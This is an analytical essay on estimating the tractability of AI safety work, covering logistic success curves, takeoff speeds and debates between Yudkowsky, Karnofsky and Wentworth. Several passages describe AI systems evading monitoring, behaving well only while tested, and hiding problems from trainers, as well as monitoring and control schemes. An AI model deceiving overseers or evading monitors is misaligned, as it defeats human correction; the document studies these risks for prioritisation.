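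Kwa lists three kinds of exception. Returns may be far from logarithmic, as with a pile of rubbish in a garden, where each truckload costs about the same to remove. A problem may be impossible to solve even in theory, or there may be no plan for solving it, as with teleportation. A commenter adds that people may not know whether their work helps or harms, and reports that the grantmaker Luke Muehlhauser thought almost all the AI governance interventions he looked into were as likely to do harm as good. Large good and bad effects can average out to a tractability near zero.

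Some people put AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, among the exceptions. In the same discussion, a commenter cites Rob Bensinger's summary that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its pessimism, saw no promising approach to the core problem. Whether this is right matters far more to a tractability estimate than the exact baseline does, because Kwa's range is a reasonable first guess only if there is such an approach.

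### Does the range hold for scenarios?

Kwa's argument is about problems. It is weaker when applied to scenarios, and the first reason is that a scenario has a deadline. It makes sense to ask what a thousand times the effort would achieve on a mathematical conjecture, because there is no time limit on proving it. But if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, nobody will have time to increase safety work a thousandfold before then. Even doubling it may be useless if the necessary experiments take three years. A problem can therefore be nearly hopeless in a particular scenario even when there is a good plan for solving it.

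It is also unclear what doubling the resources for a scenario would mean. Few researchers work on fast takeoff alone, and a method for detecting deception in AI systems might help at any takeoff speed, so the resources spent on it don't belong to any one scenario. Two analysts who agree about what the researchers will achieve could still assign them to different scenarios and get different figures for tractability as the framework defines it.

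The range doesn't limit tractability per unit of effort either. Under logarithmic returns, if doubling the effort solves 10% of a problem, one extra unit solves about 14% divided by the number of units already going in. The thousandth researcher therefore contributes about a hundredth as much as the tenth. So one more person can add much more to one scenario than to another with the same tractability in the framework. When success is already likely by default, extra effort can also raise its probability by only a few percentage points.

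Kwa's argument can still be used to check a planner's numbers. If returns are logarithmic, the figures in the table imply that doubling the effort would solve about 52% of the slow takeoff problem and 1.2% of the fast takeoff problem. Both are within Kwa's range of 1% to 100%. If only 2 units of effort were going to fast takeoff instead of 10, the same gain of 0.1 points would imply about 0.3% per doubling, which is below that range. A planner who believed that figure should be able to explain why fast takeoff is so unusually hard to influence. A deadline of a few days might be a good enough explanation, but a general feeling that the scenario is frightening wouldn't be.

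### From a change in effort to a change in risk

Estimates of tractability have to come from expert judgement, models or smaller-scale experiments, because nobody can observe the arrival of advanced AI both with and without an extra research team.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* comes close to asking experts for a change in risk. It asked 272 of them how likely each of 24 kinds of AI risk was to cause catastrophic harm by 2030 (for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage). If organisations and governments carry on as usual, the experts put the chance at 10% or more for 18 of the 24. If they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, five stay above 10%, though all 24 stay above 5%.

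The survey compares two probabilities of catastrophe but doesn't measure the effort needed to get from one to the other. If the world spent $50 billion to reduce a risk from 15% to 10%, the average reduction would be 0.1 percentage points per billion dollars. The first billion might have achieved most of the total reduction, and a donor's next million might achieve far more or far less than the average. Most of the catastrophes in the survey would also be much smaller than an AI takeover.

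In August 2026 EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, published a mathematical model of whether people can keep control of AI systems that increasingly build their own successors. The model divides the AI labour that goes into this work into two pools. Cooperative labour helps people oversee and correct later systems, while uncooperative labour makes later systems harder to oversee. Each tends to produce more of its own kind. Cooperative AI and human developers also create some uncooperative labour by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage. In simplified form:

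new uncooperative labour = (1 − f) × (leakage + reproduction of existing uncooperative labour)

Here f is the share of misbehaviour that developers have found and fixed. It rises as people and cooperative AI build better monitoring. It falls as uncooperative AI finds ways to evade that monitoring, and as automation spreads, because larger and stranger systems are harder to check. The model measures time by the growth of AI labour instead of the calendar.

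EleutherAI's central estimates start with 5% of AI labour being uncooperative and a leakage rate of about 6%. Monitoring covers half of all misbehaviour, and developers have fixed about 28%. With no change in policy, the uncooperative share rises until it settles at about 25%. The model's equations imply that by then monitoring covers only about a third of misbehaviour and developers have fixed about a fifth. EleutherAI treats an uncooperative share above 10% as high risk, a threshold it calls somewhat arbitrary. In the central estimate, the share passes 10% when AI contributes about ten times as much labour as humans do, roughly 1.4 years after the two are equal.

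The share would stay below 10% if leakage were half as high as estimated, or if uncooperative AI were about 30% worse than cooperative AI at reproducing itself. It would also stay below 10% if developers did about three times as much monitoring, or fixed known problems about six times as fast. Even an extremely high rate of fixing would only bring the share down to about 8%, because developers can't fix problems they haven't found.

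Only the last two changes, more monitoring and faster fixing, bear directly on tractability, because money and labour can provide them. EleutherAI treats lower leakage and weaker reproduction mainly as ways the world might turn out to be easier than expected. They affect how worried people should be, but they don't show what an extra million dollars from a funder would buy.

The 10% threshold also affects what counts as progress. In the model, doubling monitoring lowers the long-run uncooperative share from 25% to about 13%, and tripling it lowers the share to just under 10%. If success means staying below the threshold, only tripling counts as progress on the central path. If the danger grows steadily with the uncooperative share, doubling provides most of the benefit of tripling.

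EleutherAI also ran the model on many sets of plausible values, and 35% of these simulated worlds ended well. Rerunning them with slightly more monitoring would show how much this percentage rises, which would be much closer to a tractability estimate. A planner would still need to know what the monitoring costs and how likely a world above the line is to end in catastrophe. The 35% also depends on guesses, because EleutherAI has no direct measurement of how well uncooperative behaviour reproduces. It also assumes that all misbehaviour can reproduce, which is mostly untrue today. If only a tenth of it could, the uncooperative share would settle at about 1.5% with no extra effort.

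### What researchers can measure and what they have to judge

Experiments can show directly what a given amount of research achieves, at least on small problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten known failures in small open models. The failures included deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each for about half an hour on a single chip, and used the scores to choose what to try next.

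The score was the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that a method closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The best methods improved the models on all ten failures, including on a test the agents had never seen. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, which covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because their score was the best of about 150 attempts, while the humans had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results.

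An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips for training, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. If these results hold more widely, some safety work may be quickly becoming more tractable per dollar, and an estimate from 2024 could already be far too low. But the extra work may also become less valuable if AI companies can now do it cheaply themselves.

The share of the gap closed resembles the "percentage of the problem solved" in the three-ratio framework, but it measures progress only on a set of benchmarks. Closing half the gap on a deception benchmark doesn't halve the chance of an AI takeover. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. They warn that some failures have no benchmarks, because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build a test. If takeover is most likely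 to come from failures like these, fixing the ten measurable ones could leave the risk almost unchanged.

For research without clear measurements, someone has to judge in advance which projects are worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well people and AI models do this. Ten safety researchers scored 135 research proposals written by an AI model, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before the discussions, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After the discussions, agreement was 68% among judgements that the researchers felt strongly confident about.

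Baig and colleagues then selected 92 pairs in which one confident researcher scored one proposal at least two points higher on a five-point scale than the other. On these clearer cases, they estimate that experts agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and most others did no better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, though they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

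Some of the disagreement had simple causes, such as one researcher misreading a proposal, which accounted for 17%. Another 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and 21% came from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently. More careful reading probably wouldn't resolve these last two kinds of disagreement, but more time might resolve some of them, since a commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal.

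*TASTE* measures agreement between experts, who could agree completely and still be wrong. Nobody has carried out the proposals to see which ones reduce risk. But low agreement limits how much anyone should trust a single expert's estimate of tractability. It is much easier to judge which of two four-month projects is better than to estimate how many hundredths of a percentage point each would take off the chance of catastrophe. In the two-scenario example, fast takeoff moves into first place if its tractability is about four times higher than assumed, and the evidence so far is far too weak to rule out an error of that size.

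## Why near-certain success and near-certain failure are both hard to change

Extra work matters most when a problem might only just be solved in time. Planners who can't estimate a scenario's tractability directly can therefore learn something about it from how likely the scenario is to end well.

A success curve relates total effort, or general preparedness, to the chance of a good outcome. In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (Global Priorities Project, 2014), Owen Cotton-Barratt explains where such curves come from. Like Kwa, he assumes that a problem is solved once effort passes an unknown threshold. In hindsight, the chance of success jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, but beforehand, uncertainty about where the threshold lies smooths the jump into a gradual rise. The curve is steep where the threshold is likely to be and flat elsewhere. It is S-shaped if people expect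 a moderate amount of effort to be enough and would be surprised if it took far less or far more.

### The logistic curve

The usual S-shaped curve in this debate is the logistic curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Here p is the chance of success and s is preparedness, measured from the point where success and failure are equally likely. Solving for s gives:

s = ln(p / (1 − p))

The ratio p / (1 − p) is the odds of success. An 80% chance, for example, means odds of 4 to 1. The logarithm of the odds is called the log odds, so preparedness on this curve equals the log odds.

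The slope of the curve is how much p rises for a small increase in s. Differentiating the second formula with respect to p gives 1/p + 1/(1 − p), which equals 1 / (p(1 − p)). The slope is the inverse of that:

slope = p(1 − p)

The slope of the chance of success against preparedness is 0.25 when the chance is 50%, and 0.0099 when it is 1% or 99%. A small gain in preparedness therefore raises a 50% chance about 25 times as much as it raises a 1% or 99% chance. The gain is small at 99% because few failures are left to prevent, and at 1% because few of the possible failures are close enough to success for a little more preparedness to turn them into successes.

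The figure of 25 is specific to the logistic curve. If beliefs about the threshold instead follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the ratio is about 15. Nobody has measured the success curve for advanced AI, so the exact ratio means little, but both assumptions give a curve that is much flatter at the ends than in the middle.

The slope also measures only the effect of preparedness on the chance of success. To get tractability, a planner has to multiply the slope by the preparedness that a unit of effort produces. In the two-scenario example, the default chance of success is 40% in fast takeoff and 80% in slow takeoff, which gives slopes of 0.24 and 0.16. If a unit of effort produced the same preparedness in both scenarios, fast takeoff would be one and a half times as tractable. But in the example it is only a third as tractable, which assumes that a unit of effort produces four and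 a half times as much preparedness in slow takeoff. That might be reasonable if people in a slow takeoff can learn from experience, but it is an assumption about research and politics that can't be derived from the success curve.

### Log odds and very small chances

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used the curve in 2017 to argue that some projects are beyond saving. In MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a fictional investor, Amber, worries about a startup whose drones will buy and sell goods in poor countries. Its leader sees no need to think about security yet. Amber asks a security expert, Coral, to talk to him because she thinks raising the chance of a secure system from 0% to 10% would be very valuable.

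Coral replies that improvements multiply a project's odds of success rather than adding percentage points to its chances. The odds against this project are perhaps 1,000,000 to 1. Some tactful advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to 1, but both chances round to 0.0%. Getting to 10% would require multiplying the odds of success by more than 100,000. If the fundamentals gave the project a 15% chance, though, Coral would think it sensible to look for ways to reach 30% or 80%.

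The same fivefold improvement in the odds would raise a 15% chance to about 47%, a gain of 32 percentage points. For Amber's startup, the gain is 0.0004 points, about 80,000 times smaller. The table shows the effect of doubling the odds from other starting points.

| Chance of success before | Slope of the logistic curve | Chance after the odds double | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
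| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 1.98% | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 94.7% | 4.7 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 99.5% | 0.5 |

In 2017 Yudkowsky used the curve to explain when to give up. On April Fools' Day 2022 he applied it to humanity's survival, this time to explain why people should carry on. He thought survival so unlikely that double the chance would still round to 0%. He proposed, half in jest, that people aim to "die with dignity" rather than to survive, with dignity measured in log odds. Each doubling of the odds of survival counts as one bit of dignity, however small the odds were to begin with.

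Yudkowsky suggests aiming to raise the log odds of survival partly for psychological reasons. *MIRI's death with dignity but in 80 seconds* lists three options for people who believe nothing they do will make survival likely. They can change their psychology, which is hard; change their beliefs by talking themselves into hope; or change their goal from survival to raising its log odds. Anyone can make some progress on the log odds, even though survival itself is all or nothing.

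Log odds also suit problems that need many improvements at once. If the chance of success is one in a million, twenty independent projects that each double the odds would together raise it to 51%. The first project would add 0.0001 percentage points and the last about 17, but the order is arbitrary and each project doubles the odds. A funder who looked only at percentage points might judge each project separately and reject all twenty.

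But if the funder expects the other nineteen projects to happen, the default chance of success is 34%, not one in a million, and the project under consideration adds 17 percentage points. If the funder doesn't expect them to happen, the project adds 0.0001 percentage points, and measuring it in bits doesn't change that.

Maximising log odds can also lead to worse decisions. A commenter on Yudkowsky's proposal compared a policy that gives a certain 0.5% chance of survival with a gamble that is equally likely to lead to a 0.1% or a 1% chance. The gamble is better because it gives a 0.55% chance overall. But its average log odds correspond to a chance of only about 0.32%, so someone maximising average log odds would choose the worse policy. Log odds are useful for comparing small steps when every percentage rounds to zero, but a planner choosing between scenarios needs percentage points, because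 the expected value of the future rises in proportion to the probability of success.

### Two replies to the pessimists

Holden Karnofsky accepted the curve in 2023 but disagreed about humanity's position on it. He gave humanity a better than 10% chance of avoiding AI takeover even if the field of AI safety stopped growing and nobody had a surprising insight. He thought that aligning AI systems of roughly human level might be easy, and that simple measures such as having AI systems look for faults in one another might work well. He thought each of three arguments for despair was less than 50% likely to be right: that AI could surpass its supervisors too fast, that capable systems would almost inevitably develop dangerous ambitions, and that a few misaligned systems could defeat many aligned ones. He concluded that the future could go many different ways and that marginal effort is most valuable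 in this situation.

Karnofsky can reach that conclusion even if the chance is far below 50%. At 10%, the logistic curve is already nine times as steep as at 1%, and more than a third as steep as at its maximum. His disagreement with Yudkowsky is about how hard alignment is.

That judgement affects which work looks worthwhile. People who believe they are at the bottom of the curve tend to favour buying time and finding brilliant researchers, since only a breakthrough could help. Karnofsky thought that ordinary contributions to security, monitoring, standards and public communication would all improve the odds slightly, and that slight improvements are worthwhile in the middle of the curve.

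The other reply objects to Yudkowsky's attitude rather than his pessimism. Ladish (2022), in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, borrows an idea from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind and plays to limit the damage will usually lose. The player does better to work out which cards could still win the game, known as outs, and play as if one of them were coming. For AI risk, this means concentrating on the futures in which success is still possible. Ladish considers this strategy identical to Yudkowsky's but finds "dying" a poor motivator.

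Commenters objected that a Magic player knows which cards are left in the deck, while nobody knows all of humanity's outs. People who play to the outs they can think of may ruin others they haven't noticed. If the real out is that alignment is easier than expected, someone who takes a desperate measure because it seems like the only hope may make things worse. Ladish partly agrees, warning readers not to bet on one clever scheme and suggesting that they may need to spend most of their time looking for outs. On this view, it can still make sense to work on something that every successful plan would need, even if the rest of the plan will probably never be carried out.

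### Effort on a logarithmic scale

The horizontal axis of the logistic curve shows preparedness, but funders pay for effort. The curve may no longer be S-shaped if the axis shows effort instead.

A reader asked Cotton-Barratt whether the advice to aim safety research at fast takeoff depended on where the scenario lay on an S-shaped curve. He replied that it did, but only modestly. Nobody has robust arguments about how hard the problem is, so beliefs about its difficulty should be spread widely. He found the S shape plausible if the horizontal axis is logarithmic, with each step multiplying effort by a constant factor. In that case, extra effort probably does more towards the left of the curve than in the middle. To expect an S shape on an ordinary axis, we would need to understand the problem very well and be justifiably confident in that understanding.

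A simple formula shows why the axis matters. Let x be total effort, and let m be the effort that would give a 50% chance of success:

P = x^k / (x^k + m^k)

The odds of success are then (x/m)^k, so doubling the effort multiplies the odds by 2^k. The probability of success, plotted against the logarithm of effort, is a logistic curve, and k sets how steep it is. A high k means people are fairly sure how much effort the problem needs.

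With k = 1, the formula becomes P = x / (x + m), and its slope is m / (x + m)². The slope is highest when x is zero and falls from there, so each unit of effort adds less than the one before. With k = 2, the curve starts flat instead and is steepest when x is m/√3, where the chance of success is 25%. For any k of 1 or more, the curve is steepest where the chance of success is (k − 1) / (2k), which approaches 50% as k grows.

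The table compares the effect of one more unit of effort at different points on each curve, with the effect at a 50% chance set to 1. The logistic column assumes that each unit of effort adds the same amount of preparedness.

| Chance of success | Logistic in effort | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04 | 3.9 | 0.39 |
| 10% | 0.36 | 3.2 | 1.08 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 2.25 | 1.30 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
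| 90% | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 99% | 0.04 | 0.0004 | 0.004 |

All three curves are flat near certain success, and on a logarithmic axis they are even flatter there than the logistic curve suggests. Only the logistic curve is nearly flat at a 1% chance. The case against working on almost solved problems is therefore much more robust than the case against working on problems that look almost hopeless.

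The columns for k = 1 and k = 2 describe a single problem as effort on it grows. They don't settle how to compare two problems of different difficulty. The slope of the formula can also be written as:

slope = (k / x) × P(1 − P)

If two problems have received the same effort and have the same k, then k / x is the same for both, and the comparison again depends only on P(1 − P). Suppose k is 1 and ten researchers work on each of two problems. That gives the easier problem an even chance of being solved, but the harder one would need 990 researchers for an even chance. An eleventh researcher adds about 2.4 percentage points to the chance of solving the easier problem and 0.1 points to the chance of solving the harder one, roughly the ratio Yudkowsky's curve predicts. If 990 researchers were already working on the harder problem, one more would add only 0.025 points, about a quarter of what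 the eleventh researcher adds to that problem.

A low chance of success can be a reason to work on something else, depending on why it is low. If people have tried as hard as they have on other problems and the chance is still 1%, the problem is probably difficult and extra effort will do little. If hardly anyone has tried, extra effort may do more now than it would later, when success looks more likely.

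Early effort can still achieve nothing if we know that a large amount of work is unavoidable. The Global Priorities Project gives the example of a task with one part of unknown difficulty and one routine part that takes 1,000 units of effort. Nobody can finish it with fewer than 1,000 units, so the curve is flat at the bottom even on an ordinary axis. An AI safety plan that needs years of routine engineering on top of a scientific breakthrough would have a curve like this.

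### Uncertainty about one's position

A person who believes that humanity is probably near the bottom of the curve may still think it could be in the middle. Suppose someone gives a 10% probability to the view that the chance of success is 50%, and a 90% probability to the view that it is 1%. On the logistic curve, the expected slope is:

0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.0099 = 0.025 + 0.009 = 0.034

About three quarters of the expected effect of extra effort comes from the optimistic view, though this person thinks it is probably wrong. The split is the same on the curves with a logarithmic axis, for any value of k, if the total effort is known and only the difficulty is uncertain.

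The right procedure is to work out the slope on each view and then average the slopes. Assuming the more likely view is correct gives a slope of 0.0099, which underestimates the value of effort more than threefold. Using the average chance of success across both views, 5.9%, gives a slope of 0.056, which is about 1.6 times too high.

finm (2024), in *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, warns about a related mistake. People sometimes argue that the world isn't on track to solve a problem but that one determined push would be enough, and so credit the push with the entire value of a solution. Suppose the best guess is that a problem needs 11,000 units of effort. The world will supply 10,000 anyway, and a group could add 2,000 more. On the best guess, the group makes all the difference. But if the threshold could be anywhere between 1,000 and 1,000,000 units, with every doubling equally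 likely to contain it, the group adds:

ln(12,000 / 10,000) / ln(1,000,000 / 1,000) = 2.6%

Cotton-Barratt replied that relying on a single best guess can also make effort look worthless. If the best guess were 50,000 units, the group's 2,000 would seem to achieve nothing, but with the same spread of uncertainty they would still add 2.6 percentage points. finm recommends a "moderate fatalism", in which people accept that they probably won't make the difference but work on the problem anyway because the small chance that they will is worth the effort.

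It is easy to confuse giving more weight to futures where effort matters with thinking those futures are likely. The person in the example should choose projects largely for how well they would do in the middle of the curve, but should still expect to be near the bottom. Yudkowsky worried that people would forget this and assume away one unwelcome fact after another because each would doom them if true, until they were planning for a world that almost certainly isn't real. A commenter on Ladish's post recalled Yudkowsky saying that people can safely do this about once.

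The logistic curve supports a limit of roughly that kind. If the optimistic view, which puts the chance of success at the middle of the curve, has a 10% probability of being right, it accounts for 74% of the expected effect. If it requires two independent assumptions that are each 10% likely, its probability falls to 1% and its share to 20%. The two views contribute equally when the optimistic one has a probability of about 4%. These figures assume that the pessimistic view puts the chance of success at 1%. If it puts the chance at one in a million, practically all the expected effect comes from the optimistic view, even after two such assumptions. A planner who relies on the one-in-a-million figure should check carefully whether that much confidence is justified.

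### Wentworth's argument for the worlds where trial and error fails

John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) is an influential case for working on the most dangerous futures. The argument runs as follows:

1. In most technical fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong, fix it and try again.
2. If this works for AI alignment, humanity probably survives.
3. So if AI kills everyone, it probably does so in a world where trial and error has failed.
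4. People who want to reduce the risk should therefore focus on those worlds.

Trial and error can fail in a fast takeoff, because the first system to make the leap has to be safe on the first attempt. It can also fail through deception, because a system that behaves well only while people are testing it will pass their tests. Wentworth thinks that less dramatic failures are more robust. If a software company pays its developers to reduce the number of error messages, they may remove the messages without fixing the errors. Training AI on human approval could likewise teach it to hide problems. People may also fail to ask the right question. Someone who uses AI to design a cheap fusion generator might never think to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb.

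The claim that humanity survives if trial and error works is open to doubt. One commenter points out that a perfectly aligned AI might obey a person who wants to kill everyone, in which case solving alignment would make that easier.

The argument moves from survival in the easy worlds to danger in the hard ones, which only works if the hard worlds are considerably more dangerous. Being unable to learn from failure doesn't by itself make failure likely. *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* argues this with the example of a small science experiment next to a supervolcano. If the experiment set off an eruption that caused human extinction, nobody would get a second attempt, but the chance of that is tiny. Wentworth's examples are meant to fill this gap by describing problems that are both invisible and likely to arise.

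The recommendation to work on the hard worlds is the weakest step because it bases where effort should go on where the danger lies. This is the mistake of ranking scenarios by expected loss. Suppose trial and error works in 70% of possible worlds, and people succeed in 95% of those. The table shows the results for three chances of success in the other 30%, assuming that the stakes are equal everywhere and that a unit of effort produces the same preparedness in every world.

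| Chance of success where trial and error fails | Share of all failures that occur in those worlds | Share of the expected gain from extra effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89% | 8% |
| 10% | 89% | 45% |
| 30% | 86% | 65% |

In every row, nearly all the danger lies in the hard worlds, as Wentworth says. Their share of the gain from extra effort varies from 8% to 65%, depending on how close to hopeless they are.

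A commenter made the same objection, arguing that worlds where trial and error fails deserve attention only to the extent that people can make progress in them. Technical progress usually comes from trial and error, which is a reason to expect other methods to work less well. The commenter also doubted that trial and error either works or fails outright. Fields differ in how often people can test their ideas and how good the feedback is, and researchers can sometimes restate a problem so they can test small versions of it.

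The best reply on Wentworth's side is that much of the work he has in mind would make trial and error possible again. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what is happening inside an AI system, could reveal problems that don't show in the system's behaviour, and researchers could then test solutions to them. Another commenter expects people in successful worlds to have tested and improved many parts of a safe system, even if they could never safely test the whole.

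Wentworth can also point to the flat top of the curve. If AI companies can find and fix problems by ordinary testing, they will do most of that work for commercial reasons, and success in the easy worlds might be closer to 99% than 95%. In the middle row of the table, this raises the hard worlds' share of the expected gain from 45% to 80%. That share falls back to about half if effort in the hard worlds produces only a quarter as much preparedness, as the commenter's point about slow progress might imply. Wentworth's conclusion holds if the easy worlds are very safe and the hard ones are difficult but not hopeless.

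In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, Harms (2025) tries to estimate the chance that an extremely cautious team could avoid disaster while improving an AI step by step. The imagined AI is about human level, runs as thousands of copies, and mostly behaves as if it wants people to be able to correct it. The team reads its thoughts and examines its internal workings. Harms puts the chance of disaster at 25% from a sudden jump in capability, 50% from deception and hidden problems, and 70% from confusion about what the team should be aiming for. If these dangers are independent, the chance of success is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%. Harms describes the estimate as thinking out loud and considers the whole approach reckless.

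At an 11% chance of success, the logistic curve has a slope of 0.1, ten times its slope at 1%. If Harms is right, improving careful testing could be well worth the effort even in the worlds that worry Wentworth. For example, halving the danger from deception would raise the chance of success to about 17%.

Wentworth answered that training can reward an AI for appearing to search its own mind for bad intentions, but can't directly reward it for actually searching. He added that people who measure something easy in place of something hard usually aren't measuring what they think they are. Harms had argued that many fields face similar problems and still make progress. Wentworth thinks most of these fields either find a way around the problem, for instance because customers notice bad products, or make no real progress. But the more convincing Wentworth's argument is, the further down the curve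 it puts the hard worlds, and the less reason there is to work on them with any method that doesn't first restore good feedback.

### Firefighting and playing to your outs

Delaney names two opposite ways of choosing whether to prepare for short or long timelines. "Firefighting" is for people who think catastrophe is unlikely. Most of the danger they see may lie in unusually short timelines. The typical catastrophe might come when AI arrives earlier than in 80% of their forecasts, so they should prepare for an early arrival. "Playing to your outs" is for people who think catastrophe is very likely. They expect that if humanity survives, AI will probably have taken a long time to arrive, so they should prepare for long timelines.

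Firefighting ranks scenarios by their chance of failure, 1 − p, and playing to one's outs ranks them by their chance of success, p. The slope of the logistic curve is the product of the two, p(1 − p). When success is likely in every scenario, p is always close to 1, so a ranking by slope depends almost entirely on 1 − p. When failure is likely in every scenario, 1 − p is always close to 1, and the ranking depends almost entirely on p. So each rule is a good approximation to ranking by slope for the people Delaney assigns it to.

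The table shows an optimist and a pessimist who both consider short and long timelines equally likely, with equal stakes. Both think longer timelines are safer.

| | Chance of success, short timeline | Chance of success, long timeline | Slope, short timeline | Slope, long timeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 90% | 99% | 0.09 | 0.0099 |
| Pessimist | 1% | 10% | 0.0099 | 0.09 |

The optimist should favor preparing for short timelines by a factor of nine, and the pessimist should favor long ones by the same factor. Someone who puts the chance of success at 30% for short timelines and 70% for long ones gets a slope of 0.21 for both, so the curve gives no reason to prefer either. There is a separate dispute over whether fast takeoff, which people often associate with short timelines, is near the bottom of the curve.

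The pessimist's conclusion is easier to overturn because it relies on the flat bottom of the curve. Suppose that, by the time it matters, people will have put only a tenth as much effort into preparing for the short timeline as for the long one, and that success depends on effort as in the formula with a logarithmic axis. Dividing by effort makes the short timeline's figure ten times larger relative to the long one's. The figures become 0.099 for the short timeline and 0.09 for the long one, so the pessimist's preference disappears, while the optimist's preference for the short timeline strengthens. Delaney, who lists neglectedness among the reasons to act on short timelines, leans slightly towards them overall and suggests focusing on dates around the 30th percentile of a person's forecast.

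## Fast takeoff and short timelines: high stakes, disputed tractability

In the two-scenario example, fast takeoff has stakes of 100 and slow takeoff has stakes of 60, because people would have no time to repair their mistakes in a fast takeoff. Some researchers think this lack of time makes the scenario almost impossible to influence, while others think it makes early work unusually valuable. There is a similar dispute about short timelines, and people often conflate the two.

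### Why short timelines and fast takeoff tend to go together

*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, forecasts when AI will do nearly all the work of AI research. It does not model the takeoff after that point, when systems with better judgement than any human researcher might speed up progress enormously.

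Still, short timelines and fast takeoff are probably correlated. Forethought gives two reasons. First, if each small improvement in AI is difficult, expensive or time-consuming, AI will take longer both to reach human level and to surpass it. Second, AI can speed up its own development by improving software, designing better chips or expanding chip production. Some of these work faster than others, and companies will probably automate the faster ones first.

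*What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* finds that the speed of takeoff depends heavily on how much computation it takes to train a human-level AI. It defines takeoff as the time between AI being able to do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy and being able to do all of them. Its central estimate is that training a human-level AI with 2020 methods would take about 10^36 arithmetic operations. If 10^31 were enough, companies would need only a hundred-thousandth of the computing power and could get there sooner. Takeoff would then be significantly faster, with about a 40% chance of lasting less than a year and a 70% chance of lasting less than three years.

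Simulations in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) also link short timelines to fast takeoff. The model estimates how long AI systems take to double the speed of AI research, counting only improvements in their research judgement. In 17% of all simulations, each doubling takes less than about 0.7 times as long as the one before, which produces a very fast takeoff. The share is 35% among simulations in which AI outperforms the best human coders by 2027. A planner who gives that early date a 20% chance would put the chance of both the early date and a very fast takeoff at 3.4% if they treated the two as independent, and at 7% if they accounted for the correlation.

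The modellers built in part of this correlation by assuming that systems which improve quickly at coding also tend to improve quickly at choosing experiments. Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, isn't sure the correlation is real. On a longer timeline, companies will have far more computing power by the time AI reaches the threshold, and the first methods to reach it may use that power wastefully. He thinks this could make a late takeoff extremely fast. He also trusts the model less on takeoff speeds than on timelines.

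### The case that nobody can do much

The pessimistic argument about fast takeoff has four steps:

1. A fast takeoff lasts only days or months.
2. Most ways of reducing the risk take longer than that, or begin only once people have seen the danger.
3. Work done beforehand is a poor substitute, because researchers don't know what the system will look like.
4. One more unit of effort will therefore barely change the outcome.

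The second step draws on several practical problems. Many plans depend on warning shots, meaning accidents or discoveries that reveal a danger while people can still recover from it. There may be none in a fast takeoff. *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* argues that the risk of AI takeover would then never look much more obvious than it did when the essay appeared. A government that waited for clearer evidence before passing a law or negotiating a treaty would act too late.

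A fast takeoff also weakens technical defences. According to Forethought, the most viable ways to prevent an AI takeover use trusted, weaker AI systems to constrain stronger ones. The trusted systems can monitor the stronger ones, provide training signals, protect critical computer systems from attack and help with alignment research. If capabilities jump, the strongest trusted system may be too weak to understand what the newest one is doing. People would also have little time to use human-level AI systems for safety research before far more capable ones replaced them.

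Very few people would be able to act during those weeks. Senior staff at the leading AI company, some officials and their advisers might make important decisions, but a student halfway through a degree couldn't, and neither could a foundation that needs months to approve a grant.

Most of these problems affect work done during the takeoff. Someone choosing a project several years earlier can agree that all of them are real and still expect the project to help, as long as its results are ready when the takeoff starts. For that person, the argument depends on the third step.

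### The case for preparing early

Cotton-Barratt and Ord also started from the shortage of time, but concluded that safety research should generally focus on fast takeoff. Their argument runs as follows:

1. In a slow takeoff, people will see the danger coming, and many more of them will work on safety.
2. In a fast takeoff, few people will join in time, so the total will be not much more than what others did beforehand.
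3. The same addition makes more difference to a small total than to a large one.
4. Safety research done today therefore matters most if takeoff is fast.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord expected much more safety work once advanced AI was visibly close. Public support for it might then equal or exceed support for work on climate change, and the extra work could amount to hundreds of times everything done before. Researchers would also know what kind of system they were dealing with, which could make their work several times more valuable. Early work has the advantage that each result can build on the last, which a large group working all at once can't fully reproduce, but they thought the quantity of later work would probably outweigh this.

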